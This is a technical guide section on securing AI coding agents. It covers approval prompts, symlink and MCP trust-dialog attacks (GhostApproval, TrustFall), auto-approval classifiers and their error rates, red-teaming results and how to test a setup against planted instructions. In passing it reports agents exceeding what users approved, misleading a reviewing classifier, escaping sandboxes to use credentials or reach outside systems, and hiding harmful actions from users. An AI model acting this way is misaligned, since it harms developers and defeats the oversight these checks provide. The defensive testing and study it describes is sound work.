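### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

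All these confirmations depend on people reading what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often they do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew someone was evaluating them, but didn't know what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

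The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that only the classifier blocked 800 of them and only the testers blocked 6. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
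| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person could have stopped a command, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than by the classifier alone. People caught about 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands it misses also seem to be harder for people to recognise, so a person who reviews everything after the classifier may add less protection than people's overall catch rate of 13.6 per cent suggests.

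The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the most natural explanation for at least part of the drop is approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many.

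The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code or credentials were at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic also gives no figure from the study for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. That figure matters because a useless classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent on this test.

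Even allowing for all this, routine prompts seem unlikely to work as a team's main protection, because most people approved the dangerous command when it was on the screen. Fewer prompts should help, but the testers still missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions.

### Ask rarely, and about larger decisions

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is probably right, but the two rates measure different things. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A developer may reject a plan because it is badly designed or misses part of the request, without noticing anything dangerous. Nobody in the study had to find a harmful step in a plan, so a team shouldn't assume that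 plan review would catch one.

Plans do have an advantage that doesn't depend on these figures. A plan to replace the login system gives the reviewer a reason for each change, whereas a request to approve an edit to line 40 of one file gives them very little to judge. It makes sense for a person to review the plan, for the sandbox to contain the routine steps, and for the agent to ask again only before an action with serious consequences outside the sandbox.

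Four kinds of action justify an interruption:

- Actions that nobody can easily undo, such as deleting a database volume.
- Actions that send code or data out, such as publishing a package.
- Actions that affect other people's work, such as cancelling jobs on a shared cluster.
- Actions that give the agent more access, such as starting a new MCP server or granting a cloud role.

Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even in auto mode.

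In Claude Code, a team can require a prompt for particular commands with ask rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(npm publish *)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Ask rules still apply in auto mode and when the developer has bypassed permission checks. An ask rule that covers every shell command is weaker, because sandboxed commands skip it by default. Like deny rules, ask rules can also miss an unusual form of a command they are meant to cover. For a release, it is therefore safer to withhold the publishing token from the agent and have a person start the final step.

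If a developer refuses an action and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the agent carries on with the task. Without a comment, the agent normally stops. Writing one takes a few seconds, but it makes refusing less disruptive and may keep people from approving an action just to get on with their work.

### GhostApproval: the prompt named the wrong file

The testers in Anthropic's study could at least read the dangerous command. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes approval prompts that hid the danger from the developer. Wiz tested six coding agents with a project that contained a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Anything written to the link changes the file it points to. The link looked like a project settings file but pointed to a sensitive file in the developer's home directory, such as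 the list of keys that can be used to log in to the computer.

| Agent | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Fixed |
| Cursor | A preview of the change under the link's name | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
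| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged, with no fix yet |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, with no fix yet |

A developer who accepted the change in Claude Code, Antigravity or Cursor thought they were approving an edit inside the project, but the change was to their login keys or to a file that runs whenever they open a terminal. In Claude Code, the model had identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt didn't show it. Windsurf and Amazon Q made the change first, and the developer could only undo it afterward.

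Anthropic replied that the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit, so the scenario fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is designed to resist. It later told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the first warning may not have covered every case.

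Claude Code now handles symbolic links more strictly. According to Anthropic's October documentation, its editing tools refuse to write to a symbolic link and direct the model to the real file. They can still write through a linked folder. If that write would land outside the working folders and Claude Code asks for approval, the prompt shows the real destination. When a tool opens an approved file, it also checks that the path still leads to the same place.

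The Hacker News reports that Adversa AI, another security company, had already described the same pattern in May under the name SymJack, also in six agents. There was no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack. Anyone who has used an affected version on an unfamiliar project should still check their login keys, terminal startup file and agent settings, because Git does not list changes to files outside the project.

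### TrustFall: the dialog left out the programs it would start

In GhostApproval, the developer had already trusted the folder. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report for Adversa AI, Utevsky examined what trusting a folder authorised. A project can define its own MCP servers, and in Claude Code the project's settings could approve them in advance. Once the developer accepted the folder, the harness started the servers with the developer's full access, before the model did anything.

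Claude Code's dialog asked whether the developer had created the project or trusted it. It mentioned reading, editing and executing files in that folder, but an MCP server could also read credentials and other projects elsewhere on the computer. Version 2.1 removed the dialog's warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, along with the option to trust the folder with the MCP servers turned off.

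Utevsky found that three other command-line agents also started a project's servers as soon as the developer trusted the folder. They differed in how much they disclosed.

| Agent | Information about MCP servers in the dialog | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | None | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | A warning, with no list of servers | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | A warning and the name of each server | Trust |

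Anthropic declined the report. In its view, trusting a folder means consenting to the project's whole configuration, so anything that runs afterwards is within the boundary. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the dialog did not tell people what they were agreeing to. Adversa AI tested the other three agents only after Anthropic replied. It concluded that the problem was a convention the agents shared, which it could not report to one vendor as a vulnerability, so *TrustFall* includes no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

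The report's best evidence is a comparison of two settings in Claude Code. If a project's settings would bypass permission checks, Claude Code showed a second dialog with a red warning, and the default was to exit. If the settings approved the project's own MCP servers, it showed no second dialog, although that approval could start any program immediately. Anthropic says the two settings affect different parts of the product and the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. That explains how the difference arose, but developers still got the stronger warning for the setting that arguably did less.

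By October, Claude Code's trust dialog also listed the allow rules and extra folders that a project would add. Anthropic doesn't mention MCP servers in its description of that list. Its security documentation says new servers need their own trust verification, but in Utevsky's test, the project's settings had supplied the approval. A team should use a harmless server to check whether its installed version still allows this. An administrator can also turn off this automatic approval in managed settings. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's Alex Polyakov says his company has not often seen organisations do this.

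Build pipelines show no trust dialog. Anthropic confirms that Claude Code turns off trust verification in non-interactive runs. Utevsky found that Claude Code's official GitHub Action also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically, so a stranger's pull request could start a program. When Claude Code is run directly on outside code, the option `--setting-sources user` makes it ignore the project's settings files and MCP definitions.

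### Is trusting a folder really a choice?

Like Microsoft, Anthropic cited folder trust when it declined Forever Security's report about the built-in browser in its product, Claude Desktop. The vendors hold that the developer decides which projects to trust and is responsible for the result. Forever Security's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable", so everyone accepts the trust prompt. In his view, the prompt gives users no protection in practice.

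A good argument for the vendors' position is that a developer who downloads a project and runs its tests is running a stranger's code, with or without an agent. No dialog can establish whether that code is safe, and the product has to treat some decision by the user as final. If the product treated every file in a trusted project as suspect, the agent would have to ask about nearly everything, and the tester study suggests how people would respond.

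But developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is safe. They may want the agent to read it and explain what it does before anything runs. If one approval covers both reading the code and starting the project's helper programs, they can't allow only the reading.

Weizman's description also doesn't fit Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, as Mistral documents it. Vibe's trust dialog lists the project's configuration files. If the developer declines, Vibe prints a warning, ignores those files and continues with the developer's own settings. The developer can still use the agent, but without the project's custom rules and tools. The dialog doesn't analyse the files, so a developer who wants to accept still has to read them.

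Vibe's design weakens both sides' arguments. It shows that an agent can remain usable when a user refuses to trust a project, and a vendor that offers this option has a much better case for holding users to their answer. If an agent lacks the option, a developer can open the project in a virtual machine without credentials, where accepting the dialog puts much less at risk.

The vendors may not apply the boundary consistently either. Anthropic declined the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepted one from Noma Security the next day, according to Help Net Security. The reports may have differed in ways that justified the two decisions.

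### What a usable confirmation needs

Suppose the agent has prepared a new version of a package, and a private file has ended up in it. A prompt that asks only whether to run `npm publish` gives the developer no reason to refuse. A better one could look like this:

```text
Publish invoice-tools 2.4.0 to the public npm registry?

Package:  /home/ana/invoice-tools/dist/invoice-tools-2.4.0.tgz
Contents: 41 files, 1 not in the last release:
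          notes/customers.csv
Effect:   Anyone can download these files.
          Deleting the release will not recall copies.
Applies:  Once, to this exact package

[Do not publish]    Publish once
```

The confirmation prompt should show the resolved target, meaning what the action will affect. For a file, that is the full path after following any symbolic links. For a cloud command, it includes the account and the resource. Wiz also recommends an explicit warning when an action would write outside the project.

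A confirmation prompt should state the specific consequences of the action. Developers soon ignore a generic warning like "This may be dangerous", but they can act on one that names an unexpected customer file. The harness should work out these details itself where it can, because planted text may have influenced a summary written by the model. For an MCP server, the prompt should state which program the server starts, whether a sandbox contains it, and which files and credentials it can reach.

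Refusal should be the default, so that pressing Enter out of habit does no harm. In all four dialogs that Utevsky compared, pressing Enter granted trust. A developer who refuses must also be able to continue in some way, such as reading the project without starting its servers. The action must wait for the developer's answer, and an undo button can't guarantee that.

An approval should last no longer than the task requires. A sensible default is to approve one action at a time, with the option to approve the current session for repeated work. Creating a permanent rule should be a separate decision, made outside the prompt that is blocking the task. Not every product lets people choose an approval's scope. Cursor's approval prompt does not yet let users apply an approval to the session, the workspace or all projects, according to a reply in *Granular approval options for terminal commands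 and MCP tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

Finally, a change to what the person approved should trigger a new request. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a system that saves a fingerprint of an MCP server's definition when a user permanently approves that server for a project, and asks again if the definition changes. For the package, the harness would record the file's hash when it shows the prompt and check it again just before the upload. Without that check, the agent could rebuild the package after the developer approved it and publish files that nobody had reviewed.

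## Decide what an automated reviewer may approve

Even a well-designed approval prompt takes a developer's attention, and most actions an agent proposes don't need it. An approval classifier is a language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions in the developer's place and allows or blocks each one. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, and Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Both greatly reduce the number of prompts but make mistakes, so a team has to decide which actions it can leave to them.

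### Which actions auto mode reviews

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026:

1. It applies the team's deny, ask and allow rules. A match usually settles the matter.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, apart from a list of protected paths.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

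Allow rules can let a dangerous command skip review. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones, but a narrow rule can still allow a command with a harmful option or file name that the rule's author didn't foresee. The `autoMode.classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on, but each command then takes a little longer.

Edits in the project skip review because developers can check and reverse them with version control. But an edit can do the same damage as a command. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for infrastructure work. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 per cent were project edits that the classifier never received. For example, when the usual command-line tool for a cleanup was missing, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state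 instead.

### What the classifier receives

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also indicates to the classifier whether there is any.

Planted instructions usually arrive in tool results, and the classifier can often judge an action without seeing them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the agent's environment variables to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the agent from sending them because the user didn't ask for that. However, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

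The agent could also mislead the classifier through its explanations, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic gave the classifier both explanations and tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier receives CLAUDE.md, so a rule such as "never force push" (never overwrite the shared history) influences both the agent and its reviewer. A planted context file would also reach both, which is another reason to have an owner approve these files.

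If the agent delegates work to a subagent, the classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts. Inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a task the user never requested could look authorised. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions while the subagent works and its report at the end.

### Two stages, and what follows a refusal

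The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower review adds little to the total computation.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, usually with the name of the rule that applied, and the agent can look for a safer approach. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

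After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. A non-interactive run may have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code would end such a run, but according to the November documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action. A team that uses auto mode in a build pipeline should therefore set its own time limit.

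The developer can clear many blocks by approving the action in a message, but the message has to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. The classifier also enforces limits stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", but unlike a deny rule, those limits can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long session.

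### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. Codex runs routine commands inside its sandbox without review, and a separate agent decides only on requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as reaching a blocked address or writing outside the workspace. The table compares the two designs, with the Codex information taken from OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

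| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tool calls | Requests that go beyond the sandbox or need approval under its policy |
| Tool results | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Agent's explanations | Withheld | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning withheld |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the developer after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

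Including tool results gives the Codex reviewer more evidence about where a detail came from, but also exposes it to planted text. Codex tells its agent not to pursue a refused outcome in another way. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer approach in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

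In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate for injections fell to 90.2 per cent, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

These rates cover only the actions that reach the reviewer. An agent can delete the wrong source file inside the workspace without leaving the sandbox, so Auto-review never checks the deletion.

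### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
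| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false positives but also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones, all of the overeager kind:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 × 0.085 = 850 | 10,000 × 0.004 = 40 |
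| Dangerous actions allowed | 20 × 0.066 = 1.3 | 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 2% | 29% |

The second stage prevents 810 false alarms but lets through about two more dangerous actions. That may be acceptable for routine work, where a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. It is a bad choice if any of the 20 dangerous actions could destroy a production database. If each has an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83²⁰, or about 98 per cent.

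The 17 per cent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent, which would mean between two and six misses in this example.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it would treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits. The company says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. The 1,053-tester study suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

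### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ambiguous requests produced many more misses in a stress test by Ji and colleagues, as we would expect if consent is the classifier's main weakness. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions overall. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they chose requests that left the target or the level of risk unclear. Anthropic has changed auto mode since that test in April, so the rates may differ now. Developers can avoid some of the problem by naming the exact branch, job or folder they mean.

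Naming the target doesn't help when the command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a project. The cleanup step deletes temporary files in one project but also deletes the source code and its Git history in another, so a reviewer that receives only the command can't tell which will happen.

An alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which addresses it tries to reach. A reviewing model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state.

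Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, keeping the agent and reviewing model the same. On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent. On 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, that share fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent.

The researchers built the second set of tasks to show this weakness, and they used substitutes for Anthropic's models. The results support checking effects as well as text, but they don't give the error rate of the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't take back data that has left the container, so it blocks outside connections during the trial run. The researchers did not test Caper against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could write a program that detects the container and behaves harmlessly until later.

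A team without such a tool can get part of the benefit by running an unfamiliar build script in a disposable copy of the project and checking which files changed.

### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public, and added rules on sharing data.

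Apollo then ran the improved classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across this set and the one shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The separate set is the best evidence that the improvement extended beyond attacks Anthropic already knew about. The 12 and 7 per cent figures are less informative because they include the attacks Anthropic used to make the changes. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

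### Why the session comparison is not a randomised trial

Anthropic also compared real auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 with manually approved ones. All had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones.

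Anthropic did not randomly assign sessions to auto mode or manual approval, so the two groups may have had different users and tasks. Developers working on production systems may have preferred manual approval, and their mistakes would have done more damage in either mode, which would make auto mode look safer by comparison. The bias could also go the other way if people used auto mode for longer and riskier tasks.

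Looking only at flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look very different. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten in each mode. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts trigger a flag, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3 per cent (10/159) in manual mode and 2.4 per cent (10/417) in auto mode.

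Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, but that doesn't rule out either problem. The comparison is encouraging and fits the tester study, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

### Can a classifier be the last line of defence?

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute argued that common safeguards cannot resolve the risk of such attacks on agents built on current language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, but includes no reply from either company.

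Anthropic's general position is that auto mode carries much less risk than an average human reviewer, according to Cat Wu of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a classifier can be more reliable than a tired developer and still fail against a determined attacker. OpenAI comes closer to conceding this, since its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. A classifier can therefore reasonably replace routine approval prompts, but not a sandbox or limits on credentials.

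### What to keep from the reviewer

How much to delegate depends mainly on what a single miss would cost.

| Who decides | Suitable actions | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the action is forbidden | Sending secrets out, turning off security logs, changing the agent's own permissions | Withhold the access, and add deny rules |
| A person | Production deployments and database changes, permanent deletions, public releases, new cloud roles | Ask rules, with a separate login for the final step |
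| The classifier | Installing listed dependencies, fetching a public page, opening a routine pull request | Auto mode or Auto-review |
| The sandbox alone | Editing code and running tests in a disposable copy | File and network limits |

In Claude Code, a team can forbid an action at two levels:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"]
  },
  "autoMode": {
    "classifyAllShell": true,
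    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never delete or change data in a production database."
    ]
  }
}
```

The deny rule runs before the classifier and blocks a command that removes cloud infrastructure, but like other command rules it can miss an unusual form of the command. The `hard_deny` entry is an instruction to the classifier and can cover many different commands. Neither a user's request nor an exception can override it, but the classifier may still fail to recognise a case. Neither safeguard is as reliable as giving the agent a database account that can't make changes.

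`"$defaults"` in the team's list keeps Anthropic's built-in rules. Without it, the list replaces those rules, including the rule against sending data out. The `autoMode` block belongs in the user's or the organisation's settings, because Claude Code ignores it in a project's own files so that a downloaded project can't add its own exceptions.

Claude Code also has `soft_deny` rules, which a user can override with a specific request. Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's `soft_deny` rule too, so a rule that must apply to everyone belongs in `permissions.deny` in the organisation's managed settings.

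The defaults may also be looser than a team expects. Auto mode normally lets the agent push to any branch of the current repository, including the main one. A team that wants a person to approve changes to the main branch needs to require that approval with a rule on the server.

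## Test the whole setup against planted instructions

A team can check its sandbox, permission rules and approval prompts one at a time and still miss a gap between them. For example, the sandbox may stop shell commands from sending a file out, but a connected MCP server can still send it. To test the whole setup, the team plants harmless instructions where an attacker could put malicious ones, gives the agent an ordinary task and records what happens. The test should use the same model, harness version, permission mode, context files and MCP servers as the team's real work.

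### Choose target actions that do no harm

The target action is what the planted instruction asks the agent to do. It should need the same access as a real attack but have no effect outside the test.

| Access to test | Harmless target action | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | Send a dummy secret to a test server | The server's log |
| Writing outside the project | Create an empty file with a known name | The file exists |
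| Deleting data | Delete a worthless file | The file is gone |
| Changing standing instructions | Add a marked comment to a context file or memory | A comparison with the original |
| Changing code | Edit a marked line that the task doesn't involve | A comparison with the original |

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the first of these in 1,920 runs. They counted an attack as successful only if a mock server received the dummy secret, so nobody had to interpret the agent's replies.

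The test should run on a disposable virtual machine with test accounts and no real credentials. Before the agent starts, someone should use an ordinary script to check that the machine is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during these evaluations and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A coding task gives a model less reason to break into other systems than a cybersecurity evaluation does, but a badly isolated test machine is still dangerous.

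Claude Code's proxy blocks local addresses, so it would block a test server on the same machine even if the network allowlist were far too broad. It is better to use a separate server that the team owns, and to set the virtual machine's firewall to allow only that server and the services the agent needs.

### Run the task clean, then plant one instruction at a time

1. Record the versions of the model and harness, the permission mode, the settings and context files, and the connected MCP servers.
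2. Run the task several times with nothing planted. The target action should never happen in these runs.
3. Turn off the agent's controls and carry out the target action with a script. If the dummy secret can't reach the server even now, a later result of zero would mean nothing.
4. Turn the controls back on and ask the agent directly to carry out the target action.
5. Plant one test instruction in one channel, such as the README, and run the task at least ten times, each from a fresh copy of the machine.
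6. Repeat step 5 for every other channel in the inventory, and then with different tasks and differently worded requests.

The fourth step shows what the sandbox and credentials would stop if the model obeyed an attacker. It doesn't test an approval classifier, which may treat the developer's request as consent.

Fresh copies matter because the agent may save a planted instruction to memory or change its own settings, which would affect the next run. For a few runs, the team should instead keep the machine as it is and start a second session to see whether the instruction persists.

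In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that instructions planted in skills and tools succeeded consistently more often than those planted in the agent's surroundings, such as emails. A team that tests only web pages and documents, and skips skills and MCP servers, will therefore probably measure an attack success rate that is too low.

At least one test should involve no attacker. The team could put a file that a colleague might still need in a folder, then leave an outdated step in a context file that tells the agent to empty that folder. The right outcome is harder to define because the instruction looks legitimate, but it would be a good result if the agent asked before deleting the file.

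### What to record

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Runs in which the model requested the target action ÷ runs with a planted instruction |
| Attack success rate | Runs in which the target action happened ÷ runs with a planted instruction |
| Task completion | Runs in which the agent finished the developer's task ÷ all runs, calculated separately for clean and planted runs |
| Alert rate | Runs in which the agent or harness warned someone ÷ runs with a planted instruction |
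| False-block rate | Harmless actions that a control blocked ÷ all harmless actions in clean runs |

Suppose an instruction planted in the README leads the model to request an upload in 6 of 40 runs, and the sandbox blocks all six. The attack success rate is zero, but the attempt rate is 15 per cent, so the team is relying on the sandbox and shouldn't loosen the network rules. The success rate would also be zero if the model had never requested the upload, but then the runs wouldn't have tested whether the sandbox could block it.

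For each alert, the team should note whether it came before or after the action. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with the developer toolkits OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. They think this happens because those agents request several tool calls at once. Anyone who graded only the final reply would count such a run as a successful defence.

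Zhao and colleagues kept the proposed and executed tool calls, the tool outputs and the final response for each attack. For attacks with a concrete effect, such as a sent email or a changed security setting, they also checked for that effect directly. A team can do the same with the evidence in the first table.

### Retest after a change

A new model can behave very differently from the last one. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. This tested overreach rather than prompt injection, and the newer model did better, but a team can't assume that the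 next change will also be an improvement.

Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Test projects should therefore look like ordinary work. A copy of a real repository is better than an empty folder with one suspicious file, and the dummy secret should have the format of a real token.

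A full test makes sense after the model, harness version or permission mode changes. After a smaller change, such as a new allow rule or MCP server, one scenario per channel may be enough. Some agents update themselves in the background, so the short version is also worth running on a schedule.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Published results can help a team decide what to test, though few cover the exact setup the team uses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to take over agents running 13 models. In each scenario, they received a conversation with a piece of text missing, such as a code comment or a pull request description,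 and wrote the missing text.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of about 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.51 per cent) than in scenarios with other tools (4.82 per cent).

An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final response. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hidden it in about half of those. The headline rates therefore leave out many harmful actions that the agent disclosed.

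Unlike most real attackers, participants could also read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, and all of them are now old.

The competition's results on reusing attacks across models will probably stay relevant longer. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. In a sample of attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers have published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they failed against every closed model. A team that runs these attacks against a commercial agent should therefore expect almost all of them to fail, and that result wouldn't show that the agent is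 safe.

### Tests in which the agent runs a stranger's code

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, LivePI, included four cases in which a coding or setup task led the agent to a repository or package controlled by an attacker. All four attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers ran each case only once per model. With so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as 40 per cent for the models where all four attacks succeeded, and anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The results show that the problem is serious, but there are far too few of them to rank the models.

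In these cases, the harmful behaviour was in the code itself. Once the agent ran it, the attack no longer depended on the model mistaking data for an instruction.

The same is true of *Beyond the Payload*, which explains why the task made such a large difference there. Zhu and colleagues planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories, gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks, and let it act without approval.

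| Task | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 |
| Install and build the project | 24.9 |
| Add a feature | 14.8 |
| Fix a bug | 8.6 |

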